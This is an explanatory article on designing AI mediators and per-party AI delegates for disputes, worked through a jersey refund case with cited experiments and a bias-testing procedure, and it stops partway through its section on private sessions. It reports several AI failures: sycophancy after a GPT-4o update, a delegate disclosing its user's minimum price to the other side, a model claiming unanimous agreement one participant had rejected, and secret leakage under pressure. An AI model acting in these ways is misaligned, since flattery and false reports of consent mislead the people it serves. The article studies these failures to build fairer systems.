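# One Shared AI Mediator or a Separate AI Delegate for Each Disputant

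## Whom the AI works for, and four ways to arrange it

AI-assisted dispute resolution is the use of an AI system to help people in conflict reach an agreement. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to respond in ordinary language. It can act as a mediator, who helps the parties without taking sides, or as an advocate, who represents one of them. These roles carry different duties, and two people who ask an AI for help together have usually not chosen which role it should take.

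*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) uses a small dispute of the kind people might bring to such a system. A buyer orders a basketball jersey online for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller refuses a refund, saying the buyer misread the listing. Each then posts a bad review of the other. They have four issues to settle: the refund (none, partial or full), the buyer's review, the seller's review, and whether either side apologises.

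### Mediators and advocates

A mediator has no client. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution define mediation as a process in which an impartial third party helps the disputants to communicate, negotiate and come to a voluntary decision. Impartiality means freedom from favouritism, bias or prejudice. A mediator who cannot be impartial must decline the case or withdraw. Mediators must also disclose any relationship that could reasonably raise doubts about their impartiality, and should not take a fee that depends on the result. In the jersey dispute, a mediator could ask the seller whether getting the jersey back would change their answer on the refund, but could not order the seller to pay it.

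An advocate owes loyalty to a client. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict of interest when representing one client would be directly adverse to another, or when there is a significant risk that duties to someone else will limit the lawyer's work. Written consent from every affected client can cure some of these conflicts, but even then no lawyer may act for both sides of a claim in the same litigation. The North Carolina State Bar applies the same principle to negotiation in the comments on its own *Rule 1.7*. One lawyer may help several founders set up a business together, but may not represent several parties to a negotiation whose interests are "fundamentally antagonistic".

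A lawyer with two clients has a duty to use what the lawyer knows to help each of them. If one client asks the lawyer to keep something important from the other, the North Carolina State Bar therefore expects the lawyer, with limited exceptions, to withdraw. A mediator can listen to both parties' secrets because the mediator has no duty to use what one party confides to help the other.

Lawyers can also work as mediators. The American Bar Association's *Rule 2.4* allows this because the people they assist as mediators are not their clients, and it requires them to tell anyone without a lawyer so. Under *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), a lawyer-mediator should not tell a party that a settlement is in that party's best interest, since the party may take this for a lawyer's advice, but may give truthful information that makes the answer obvious. An advocate may play down a client's willingness to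 compromise, which negotiators expect of each other, but a mediator who knows that the other side would go higher may not call the present offer the other side's best. The American Bar Association reasons that people discount what an opponent's lawyer tells them and have no similar reason to be on guard with a neutral.

These rules govern people, but the incompatibility applies to software too. A chatbot that assures the buyer that a deal is good for the buyer, then assures the seller that it is good for the seller, is advising two opposed clients rather than mediating.

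### The ambiguous principal

An agent's principal is the person whose interests and instructions it is supposed to serve. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, lists Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build on the model) and users as principals. Other people can take part in a conversation without being principals. If Claude negotiates for one person, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

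That is a workable rule for an AI advocate. It is harder to apply when the buyer and the seller both type into the same chat, because then both are users. The AI then has an ambiguous principal, meaning that it serves several people whose wishes conflict and has no clear rule for whose wishes count.

Part of the trouble is the chat format. A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company intends its models to behave, lists five of these labels, or roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The user role covers end users and is also a catch-all for other data. There is no separate role for a second person with opposed interests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workaround, in which the application puts everyone's messages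 in the user role and adds the writer's name before each. The model can then read who wrote what, but the format still labels all these people's messages as coming from one user.

The roles matter because they determine whose instructions prevail. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification ranks developers above users. Between messages of equal rank, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one that it contradicts. This makes sense for one person who changes their mind, but applied literally to two disputants, it would favour whoever wrote last. If the buyer asked for a draft with a full refund and the seller then asked for one with no refund, the seller's version would stand until the buyer wrote again. OpenAI does not say that the rule has this effect, and a capable model will often infer from the names that two people disagree. Still, it would be better for the model to have a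 rule for this case than to improvise.

Training pushes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard method, in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer, usually reduces those preferences to a single score. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among several changes, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a rating records the user's approval, so a buyer's thumbs-up doesn't measure how the answer affected the seller. The model became more sycophantic, tending to agree with and flatter its users. It validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the changes together weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour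 agreeable answers.

Yang and colleagues put the missing rule into a formula. Each user i has a utility U_i, a number for how well an action serves that user, and the AI should choose the permitted action with the largest weighted sum:

w_1 × U_1 + w_2 × U_2 + …

The weights have to come from outside. In a company, rank can supply them. In one of the paper's tests, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's, but even with that ranking, nearly all the models compared carried out instructions less accurately when requests conflicted. Neither a buyer nor a seller outranks the other, and without an explicit rule, the paper suggests, models may favour assertive wording or the more dominant story. This is a conjecture that has not been measured in ordinary disputes, but it is worrying because the more assertive party does not always have the better case.

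The operator can fix some of this with its own instructions. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, and in a system like OpenAI's, a developer's instruction outranks anything either party types. This settles whose instructions the AI follows but not how large the refund should be, because "be neutral" doesn't specify an amount. Whoever writes the instruction also gains power over both disputants.

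### What the buyer and the seller want

To make outcomes comparable, Hale and Gratch asked each participant playing the seller to spread 100 points over the four issues. GPT-4o always played the buyer, with fixed points based on the averages of people who had played the buyer in an earlier study. The sellers' figures below are also averages.

| Issue | Buyer wants | Buyer's points | Seller wants | Seller's points |
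|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Full refund | 57 | No refund | 38.9 |
| Buyer's review | Keep it up | 14 | Have it removed | 30.3 |
| Seller's review | Have it removed | 16 | Keep it up | 15.7 |
| Apology | Receive one | 13 | Receive one | 15.1 |

A party's score is the total points for what it obtains, and a partial refund gives each side half its refund points. Real sellers varied a good deal (the standard deviation on the refund was 20.4 points), so treating the averages as one seller is a convenient simplification. Participants' preferences were also not fully settled, since their original rankings correlated only moderately (0.58) with the ones they gave after the dispute.

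In negotiation theory, a party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car seller who asks $15,000, hopes for at least $12,000 and will walk away below $11,500. The seller's reservation value is $11,500, and the seller has good reason to hide it, because a buyer who learns it need not offer more.

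The experiment scored no deal in the jersey dispute as zero for both sides, and participants who walked away also lost their bonus. Any agreement that gives a party some points therefore beats walking away. Outside the laboratory, the seller would be in a stronger position. A seller who walks away keeps the money, and the bad review stays up. On the same scale, that outcome is worth 54.6 points to the seller, while the buyer is left with a review worth 14. Scoring no deal as zero makes both sides equally keen to settle, which is rarely true in real disputes.

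Joint gain is the value the parties create when each gives way on what matters less to them. Suppose a buyer and a seller first compromise on a partial refund, with both reviews left up and no apologies. The buyer scores 42.5 and the seller 35.15. The seller then offers a full refund, and in return the buyer takes down their own review. The larger refund takes 19.45 points from the seller and gives the buyer 28.5. Removing the review takes 14 points from the buyer and gives the seller 30.3. Both end up better off, with 57 points for the buyer and 46 for the seller, about 25 more in total.

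Both sides care most about the refund, so the trade available to them is not obvious, and a mediator who notices it has done something useful. Hale and Gratch measure the scope for trades by how differently the parties spread their points (one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists), on a scale from 0 to 1. For the buyer and the average seller, this comes to only about 0.08.

Trades do not settle everything. Apologies add to both scores because neither side loses points by giving one, though angry people may see that differently. The total is highest when the buyer gets a full refund, both reviews are removed and both sides apologise, which gives the buyer 86 points and the seller 45.4. With a partial refund instead, the buyer gets 57.5 and the seller 64.85. That lowers the total by about 9 points, but the seller would much prefer it. The scores don't show which outcome is fair, and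 even adding them together assumes that a point means as much to one party as to the other.

In the weighted sum, the refund depends entirely on the weights. The buyer gets a full refund if the weights are equal, and no refund if the seller's weight is more than about 1.47 times the buyer's. An AI that drafts a settlement uses some such weighting, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Four designs

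There are four main ways to arrange the process. The first two use a single AI as mediator. In the third, an AI drafts from separate written contributions. In the fourth, each party has a delegate, an AI that acts for that party only. Each party gives its delegate a mandate, which consists of the party's goals and limits and what the delegate may agree to.

| Design | Who sees what | Who drafts | Who decides | Where the conflict is worked out |
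|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversation | Both parties and the AI read every message; the AI may also know each side's priorities | The AI suggests terms, and so can the parties | Both parties, by accepting or walking away | In the open exchange and in the AI's suggestions |
| Private sessions | Each party sees its own talks with the AI and whatever the other allows the AI to pass on; the AI sees both | Usually the AI | Both parties | In the AI's choice of what to pass on and propose |
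| Individual input collection | Each party writes or ranks alone; the AI reads everything; both see the draft | The AI | Both parties, by approving or revising the draft | In the way the AI weighs the contributions |
| A delegate each | Each delegate knows its own party's mandate and sees the other side's offers | The delegates, through offer and counter-offer | Each party, or its delegate within the mandate | In the mandates and in the bargaining |

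The last column matters most. In every arrangement, the buyer wants the money back and the seller wants to keep it. Each alternative to the shared conversation moves that conflict to another step, where different people can see it and different things can go wrong.

In a shared conversation, it is unclear which party the AI works for, but both parties can read its messages. If it leans towards the buyer, the seller can object.

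In a private session, one party talks to the mediator without the other present. Suppose the buyer confides that a partial refund would be enough. Under the *Model Standards*, a human mediator may not convey this to the seller, directly or indirectly, without the buyer's consent. But if the mediator then proposes a partial refund, the proposal itself may reveal the buyer's position. Part of the dispute over the money now depends on the mediator's discretion, which neither party can observe.

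Collecting each party's input separately removes the advantage of writing last or interrupting most, since both parties finish before the AI begins. But the draft must still include a refund figure, so the parties can disagree about the rule the AI uses to choose it. A rule that maximises the parties' total gain favours the full refund here. Other rules, such as maximising the Nash product (the two parties' gains multiplied together), are meant to pick a more balanced deal.

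When each disputant has a delegate, each AI serves one person, as a lawyer does. The single-user habit still causes trouble, because a delegate spends much of its time talking to the opponent. Li and Shi, one of whom works at Pine AI, whose agents handle customers' phone disputes, argue that "help whoever you are talking to" is then exactly the wrong aim. In their used-car example, the other side asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent answers $12,000. A delegate has to stay loyal to its user while the other side flatters it, presses it and invents deadlines. If both delegates hold firm, the refund depends on the mandates and on which one bargains better, and the buyer and the seller may have had very different amounts to spend on a delegate.

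## Running one AI mediator in a shared conversation

Researchers first tested AI mediators for shared conversations on disputes that were already over. In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 and novice human mediators decide where to step into recorded jersey disputes and what to say. Of 106 raters, 71 preferred the AI's intervention. The paper also cites work by Tan and colleagues in which language models did at least as well as novices on hand-written disputes. But raters reading a transcript cannot tell whether the disputants would have settled if the mediator had stepped in, so researchers then put an AI into live disputes.

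### Ground rules

Before the conversation starts, the operator should tell both parties that the AI represents neither of them and that it can suggest terms but not impose them. The operator should also tell them what the AI knows about each party and who supplies it. For example, a buyer would want to know if the online marketplace running the AI earns a commission from sellers.

The chat also needs rules about who may write when. Hale and Gratch made the buyer and the seller alternate, one message at a time, so neither could fill the chat while the other was thinking. Neither could propose a final deal or walk away until they had exchanged eight messages. Outside a laboratory, a party can leave the chat at any time, but requiring a minimum number of messages before formal offers may still keep an angry first message from ending the talks.

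Having the parties alternate evens out how many messages they send, but not how much they get across. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experiment on group decisions, AI facilitators addressed a member directly in 68% of their messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, and the least forthcoming member of each group shared more facts. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), which used a charity allocation task, found no consistent change in how evenly members took turns. Asking the quieter party by name is sensible, but the members of these groups were not in dispute with each other, and it may not work on someone who is silent out of anger.

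### When to step in

Hale and Gratch split the job between two models. After every message, a small one (GPT-5 mini) rated the need for an intervention from one to ten, and any score above seven prompted a larger one (GPT-5) to write. The small model wrote nothing to the parties, which kept the chat fast. Its instructions were to let the parties settle things themselves where possible, to consider how recently it had stepped in, and to look for five things:

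- hostile language or personal attacks
- deadlock
- misunderstanding
- a demand the other side could not possibly meet
- a request for help from one of the parties

The threshold came from an earlier trial on recorded disputes, and there is some evidence that such scores identify the right conversations. When Hale and colleagues had GPT-4 score 1,782 recorded disputes, the average score was 5.51 in those that ended without a deal and 3.16 in those that settled. Using a separate model to judge timing also seems worthwhile. *GroupGPT* (2026) describes an assistant for group chats whose timing ratings fell from 4.38 to 3.11 when the developers removed the model that decided whether to speak.

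Whether an AI mediator helps by stepping in depends on how the parties behave. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations among several parties, all played by Claude Sonnet 4, using training cases from Harvard Law School. It compared a simple AI mediator with a more elaborate one that first looked for misperceptions, strong emotions, reasoning errors and breakdowns in communication. GPT-4.1 scored how far the parties agreed. The table shows the rise in agreement, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten.

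| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating: open to the other side's views | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding: easy topics first, hard ones sidestepped | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing: firm positions, own interests first | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

Each figure averages 30 conversations, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the avoiding parties made less progress with either mediator than with none. Perhaps they were working through the easy topics at their own pace and the mediator interrupted them. If two people are quietly settling the reviews before they discuss the refund, the operator should probably leave them alone.

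### What to say, and who accepts

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li et al., 2026) divides mediation into three stages: finding out what happened, working on the parties' positions, and settling the terms. The mediator goes back a stage if someone needs more reassurance. The dataset reconstructs 972 real cases from published books, with strategies taken largely from official Chinese mediation manuals. Some strategies are familiar, such as asking one party to consider the other's position, while others are more directive, such as telling a young couple that there is no need to dwell on who is right. The mediators in these cases speak about half the time.

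Hale and Gratch's AI was directive in another way: it was quick to propose terms. This style is called evaluative mediation, whereas a facilitative mediator mostly helps the parties talk. In one message, the AI offered the buyer and the seller two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would remove or update their review and give 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. A human mediator in the same experiment told the parties that both would have to compromise, but did not propose specific terms in that message.

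Offering two packages also lets the AI learn what a party cares about from its choice. The AI should give its reasons in the chat, because any package favours somebody to some extent and a party who can see the reasoning can object to it. Liu and colleagues found essentially no correlation (0.01) between how intelligent GPT-4.1 judged an intervention to be and how much agreement improved afterwards, so a wise-sounding message is not evidence of progress. They suggest that entrenched parties reject good ideas, and that good mediation sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open.

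Only the parties can accept a deal. In Hale and Gratch's system, one side proposed a deal and the other accepted it through a menu, so the AI never had to infer consent from the conversation. This precaution is sensible because, in a scheduling test by Yang and colleagues, the older model Llama 3 70B wrote that everyone agreed on a meeting time after one participant had explicitly said otherwise.

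### The live experiment

For the live test, Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller and 50 to act as mediators, through the crowd-work site Prolific. Each seller faced the GPT-4o buyer with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were novices who had the same instructions as the AI. They earned a bonus only if the parties settled, and a larger bonus if the deal achieved more of the available joint gain.

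| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | none |
| Openings used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | none |

The clearest difference is in the last row. The AI suggested trade-offs at more than a third of openings, while the novices hardly ever did (t = 8.00, p < 0.001). An opening is any point after a party's message when the mediator could have spoken.

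The AI also reduced negative emotion. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each seller message expressed various emotions, with each message's ratings adding up to one. Anger, fear and sadness together fell from 0.24 just before an AI intervention to 0.18 just after it (t = 3.20, p < 0.01). People often cool down after an outburst anyway, so Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. Negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points or after the human mediators' messages, and the three conditions differed significantly (F(2,154) = 4.57, p = 0.01). Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI (t = −2.61, p = 0.01), but the difference between conditions was not significant (p = 0.11).

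These ratings may be unreliable. When people rated 50 of the sellers' messages, their averages agreed moderately with GPT-4.1's ratings on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all on sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Fear was one of the two emotions that contributed most to the result, so the evidence best supports the finding for anger.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the scope for trades increased. The advantage in the two parties' combined points did grow, but the result just missed statistical significance (β = 0.37, p = 0.056). The effect was significant for the seller's points (β = 0.39, p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (β = 0.27, p = 0.16). A walkaway counted as zero points, so these figures mix the quality of the deals with the chance of reaching one. The analysis also left out the disputes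 without a mediator, so it doesn't show that an AI mediator produces better deals than none.

The AI didn't clearly help people settle, either. The differences in the share of disputes that ended without a deal were well within chance (χ² = 1.262, p = 0.53), but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect on that share, compared with no mediator, runs from a decrease of 25 percentage points to an increase of 11.

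Two features of the design limit what an operator can take from it. First, the buyer was always an AI, which Hale and Gratch name as a primary limitation. GPT-4o may accept a mediator's suggestion more readily than an angry person would, and it has no personal stake in the dispute. Second, the conversation was not fully shared, because both the human and AI mediators could privately see how each side had divided its 100 points among the issues. The comparison between them is fair because they had the same information. But an AI mediator that starts without it has to ask each party about priorities in front of the other, and a seller who says openly that the refund matters less than the review weakens their own bargaining position.

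### When users give conflicting instructions

Yang and colleagues tested whether 26 models could keep several users distinct and follow a rule about whose wishes count. In their benchmark, Muses-Bench, the AI should choose the action with the highest weighted sum of users' utilities, subject to hard constraints. It may not satisfy a lower-ranking user at the expense of a higher-ranking one, and it may not reveal private information to anyone without permission.

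The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, people of different rank send requests, and the model must choose the right ones and carry them out. In the access task, the model guards confidential records such as salaries while unauthorised users try to get them through pressure, false credentials and role-play. In the scheduling task, the model must find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the newest models tested.

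| Model | Chooses the right requests | Carries them out | Keeps secrets | Serves authorised users | Schedules the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |

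Conflicting requests reduce accuracy much more in some models than in others. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 86% of instructions correctly when users' requests were compatible and 62% when they clashed. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2% to 91.2%.

AI models also leak more secrets as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost no secrets, but it also withheld answers from many people who were entitled to them. The parties in a shared chat can already read each other's messages, so leaks matter mainly when the AI holds information that isn't in the chat, such as the point allocations in Hale and Gratch's experiment. A seller who keeps asking the AI about the buyer's priorities may eventually learn them.

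Keeping track of who wants what is hard in itself. Yang and colleagues reran the scheduling task with the same calendars but a single organiser who spoke for everyone, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models. In another variation, they gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models handled this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it still gave some weight to seniority.

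Yang and colleagues say that they test compliance with explicit policies, not how to combine people's preferences in general. Compliance has a correct answer because someone has set the ranking, but a buyer and a seller have no such ranking. A model could therefore score 100 on Muses-Bench and still favour whichever disputant writes better.

### Order, length and persistence

The best evidence of such leanings comes from AI judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations decided who should win. Each advocate argued both sides of every case, so a judge unaffected by which model was arguing would have let each advocate win half the time. The stronger advocate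 won about 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Judges should respond to better arguments, and some of this effect probably reflects legal substance. But GPT-4o was consistently the least persuasive advocate to the AI judges, and neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The models seem to respond to something in the arguments that trained readers don't. In a shared chat, that could favour the party who writes more fluently or has another AI write for them.

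Suttle and Lillis then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments and changed nothing else. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. There was no general advantage in going first. By the reported p-values, two configurations significantly favoured the first party and five the second, although the paper's text gives a total of eight biased models. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the least stable, changing its verdict in 58% of trials. It favoured neither position overall, but a party could still lose because of the order.

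Some of these verdict changes are random. As a baseline, Suttle and Lillis measured how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. If a model does so 89% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will differ in up to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11 of cases, or about 20%. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort was that consistent and changed its verdict in only 13.8% of cases when the order was reversed, so order may not have affected it at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, was 97% consistent, so chance would change its verdict in at most about 6% of cases, but its verdict changed in 18.1%. Unless the arguments themselves made its answers less stable, order did affect this model.

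The effect of length also varies between models. In the same experiment, the four Qwen configurations favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges on answers padded with filler, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version.

Repeated objections look more dangerous. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models more often endorse a conflicting answer when a user raises it as a follow-up objection than when they see both answers side by side. Suttle and Lillis found a large effect of this kind in Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict on a case 11% of the time when the prompt included an argument against that verdict but not the verdict itself. It changed its verdict 55% of the time when the prompt included both, so that the argument came as a reply. GPT-5.1's rate fell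 slightly, from 17% to 11%. These tests had only one user, and a second party who answers back may well cancel the effect. But if the AI proposes a partial refund and only the seller objects, the next proposal may drift towards the seller because the seller spoke last.

There is less evidence on assertive tone. *SDARE-Bench* (2026), which tests how models handle stigmatising remarks, found that models did worse in group conversations and tended to go along with the dominant view. This social pressure differs somewhat from one disputant sounding more certain than the other. But in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), simulated AI jurors kept their verdict in about 70% to 80% of cases after reading a statement from the defendant.

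All these experiments used AI judges, jurors or assistants. There seems to be no published test of whether order or tone influences an AI mediator in a live dispute, so an operator would have to run one.

### The swap test

A swap test reruns the same dispute with the parties' order, names or tone exchanged to see whether the AI's proposal changes.

1. Take a conversation up to the point where the AI makes a proposal, and choose one thing to record, such as whether it proposes a full refund.
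2. Write a second version with a single change. To test order, put the seller's opening account before the buyer's. To test names, exchange them. To test tone, rewrite the angry party's messages calmly and the calm party's angrily, and leave every fact and demand as it was.
3. Ask someone else to check that the two versions contain the same facts.
4. Run each version many times, always in a fresh conversation and with the same model, instructions and settings.
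5. Compare the gap between the versions with the gap that chance alone would produce.
6. Repeat the test on other disputes. A mediator that is even-handed about jerseys may not be so about rent.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful template for the material. It uses 60 disputes, ranging from overhanging trees to child custody, each with one set of facts and an account from each side. The model always sees both accounts in full and is told which party is the user. Because it has the same information whichever party is the user, any change in its answer must come from who is asking.

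Testing whether an AI mediator favours whoever gives their account first takes more runs than people tend to expect. Suppose the AI proposes a full refund in 6 of 10 runs when the buyer's account comes first and in 4 of 10 when the seller's does. A mediator that proposed a full refund half the time regardless of order would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, in about half of all such tests. With 100 runs for each order, the same mediator would show a gap as large as 60 against 40 less than 1% of the time.

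The operator needs about 100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 400 runs of each, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed.

These figures assume a mediator whose proposals vary a lot from run to run, but many models are steadier. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to its models 33 times, 21 with the options in one order and 12 in the other. In 82.7% of cases, the model gave the same answer every time. With a model like that, a few runs per dispute are enough to start with, and testing more disputes is more useful than adding runs. If the AI proposes a full refund in all four runs with one order and in none of the four with the other, a split that extreme would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

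Replaying a fixed transcript tests only one proposal, because changing who speaks first also changes every later reply, as *When Order Matters* (2026) points out about debates between AI agents. To test the whole mediation, the operator has to rerun the conversation from the beginning with simulated parties, like those in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), whose assertiveness and cooperativeness the experimenter can set. An early lean may also disappear before it does any harm. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), all the agents, including a neutral one, at first leaned towards whichever side had spoken first, but the effect had largely gone by the closing remarks.

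A mediator can pass all of these tests and still be unfair. If it always sides with sellers, changing the order or the names will not reveal the bias, because the seller is still the seller in both versions. Swapping the roles would change the facts of the dispute. To find this kind of bias, the operator has to check whether the mediator's proposals across many disputes follow the rule it was supposed to apply.

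If it turns out to matter which party goes first, the operator can have the AI draft a proposal under each order and show both to the parties. Drawing lots is simpler and gives each side the same chance of the advantage, but one side still gets it.

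## Holding private sessions with each party

In a private session, the seller can tell the mediator that they care more about the review than the refund without weakening their position with the buyer. Human mediators call this a caucus. Wissler and Hinshaw report in *Mediators' Views of What Can Be Achieved Better in Initial Joint Sessions* that, over the past decade, mediations have increasingly opened with separate meetings rather than with everyone together.

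### Why talk to people separately

Suppose the used-car seller will walk away from any offer below $11,500 and the buyer would pay up to $12,500. Any price in between suits both. But the seller has good reason to claim a minimum of $13,000, and the buyer a maximum of $11,000. If each believes the other, they will part without a deal. A mediator who has heard both real limits in private can tell them to keep talking if the limits overlap, or save everyone time by telling them to stop if they don't. Jennifer Brown and Ian Ayres made this economic case for private sessions in 1994.

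Even the bare news that a deal exists reveals something. The buyer learns that the seller would accept $12,500 or less, though not how much less. A specific proposal can reveal far more. If the mediator always proposes the midpoint, here $12,000, a seller who knows this can work out the buyer's limit:

2 × 12,000 − 11,500 = 12,500

If the proposal isn't binding, the seller can then turn it down and hold out for $12,500. Picking a price at random from the overlap reveals less.

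The argument also depends on the parties telling the mediator the truth. *Managing a conflict* (2021) points out that disputants may be reluctant to reveal what they know, so the process has to give them a reason to share it. Confidentiality is one such reason, but it doesn't stop a party from overstating its limit to get a better proposal.

*The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation* (Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy, 1988) gives some less economic reasons for private sessions. With the opponent out of the room, people have less cause to be angry and can suggest an idea without seeming to concede, and the mediator can be warm to one party without looking biased to the other. But nobody is there to correct a false accusation, a persuasive party may win the mediator over, and the party left waiting may spend the time strengthening their case with friends. An AI can at least remove the waiting,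 because it can talk to each party privately at the same time.

A mediator who meets people separately is also the only person who knows what each side has heard. James Coben, a law professor and mediator, describes how a mediator may exaggerate progress in an early private session to keep a party negotiating. The same mediator could tell the seller that the buyer has nearly reached their limit, and tell the buyer that the seller has hardly moved. The American Bar Association forbids lawyer-mediators to misstate the other side's position in this way, and an operator should give an AI the same rule. Compliance is easier to check with an AI because it leaves full transcripts. An auditor can compare the transcripts of the two sessions to see whether the AI described an offer the same way to both parties.

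### Setting up the sessions

The operator should first tell both parties who can read their sessions. "Private" means hidden from the other party, but the operator, the company that supplies the model and any human supervisor may still see everything. Both parties should then answer the same intake questions, since someone who talks to the AI for longer has more chances to persuade it.

Each session should have its own instance of the model, a separate running copy with its own conversation history. The operator has to turn off any memory feature that carries information between conversations, and store each party's documents separately. An instance that has never received the buyer's secrets can't reveal them, whatever the seller asks.

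Before the session ends, the party decides what may leave it. For the buyer in the jersey dispute, the list might look like this:

| What the buyer has told the AI | What may leave the session |
|---|---|
| Order details and photographs of the jersey | Everything, to the seller |
| What went wrong | A summary, once the buyer has read and approved it |
| How the buyer divides 100 points among the issues | The numbers, to the program that compares packages but not to the seller |
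| The smallest refund the buyer would accept | Only whether it overlaps with the seller's limit |
| The nephew's illness | Nothing, unless the buyer wants the seller to know |
| Opinions of the seller | Nothing |

Something still has to combine the two records, and the design can fail at this step. If a third instance reads both transcripts and drafts a settlement, the parties again have a shared mediator, and it is unclear whom it acts for. It may also favor the more fluent account or the one it reads last. The parties are less able to object than they would be in a shared conversation, because neither can see everything the AI is working from.

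This step becomes much simpler if only the agreed fields cross over. The jersey dispute has 48 possible packages: three levels of refund, each review up or down, and an apology or none from each side. An ordinary program can score them all from the two lists of points, and neither party's tone or eloquence affects the calculation. Somebody still has to choose the rule for picking a package, but both parties can read it beforehand. The fields should be numbers or fixed options wherever possible, because a free-text summary can carry almost anything across, including the AI's impression of who is being reasonable.

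### Comparing secret limits without a mediator

The parties may not need to trust a mediator with their limits, the most sensitive field. Secure computation uses cryptographic methods to let people calculate a result from private numbers without showing those numbers to anyone. Suppose the car's price can move in steps of $500 from $10,000 to $15,000, which gives 11 possible limits.

1. The seller's computer prepares 11 locked answers, one for each maximum the buyer might have. The answers for $11,500 and above contain "yes", and the others contain "no".
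2. Through a technique called oblivious transfer, the buyer's computer opens the answer for $12,500. It can't open any of the others, and the seller's computer can't tell which one it opened.
3. The buyer reads "yes" and tells the seller that their limits overlap.

This basic version relies on both sides to follow the procedure and on the buyer to report the answer honestly. The parties should also run it only once, because a buyer who could repeat it with different maximums would find the seller's limit within four tries. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities.

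Disputes over several issues need a larger calculation, and Sakuma, Kawachi and Okuhara evaluated how such methods scale for them in a paper for the *20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support Systems* (2025). For a small dispute, it may be enough for a neutral person or a simple program to take a sealed figure from each side and announce only whether the two overlap, although the parties then have to trust that person or whoever runs the program. With either method, a party who wants to keep their limit secret from the AI must also keep it out of the chat.

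### What happened when human mediators did this

No experiment seems to have compared private and shared sessions with an AI mediator on the same disputes. The nearest evidence comes from human mediators.

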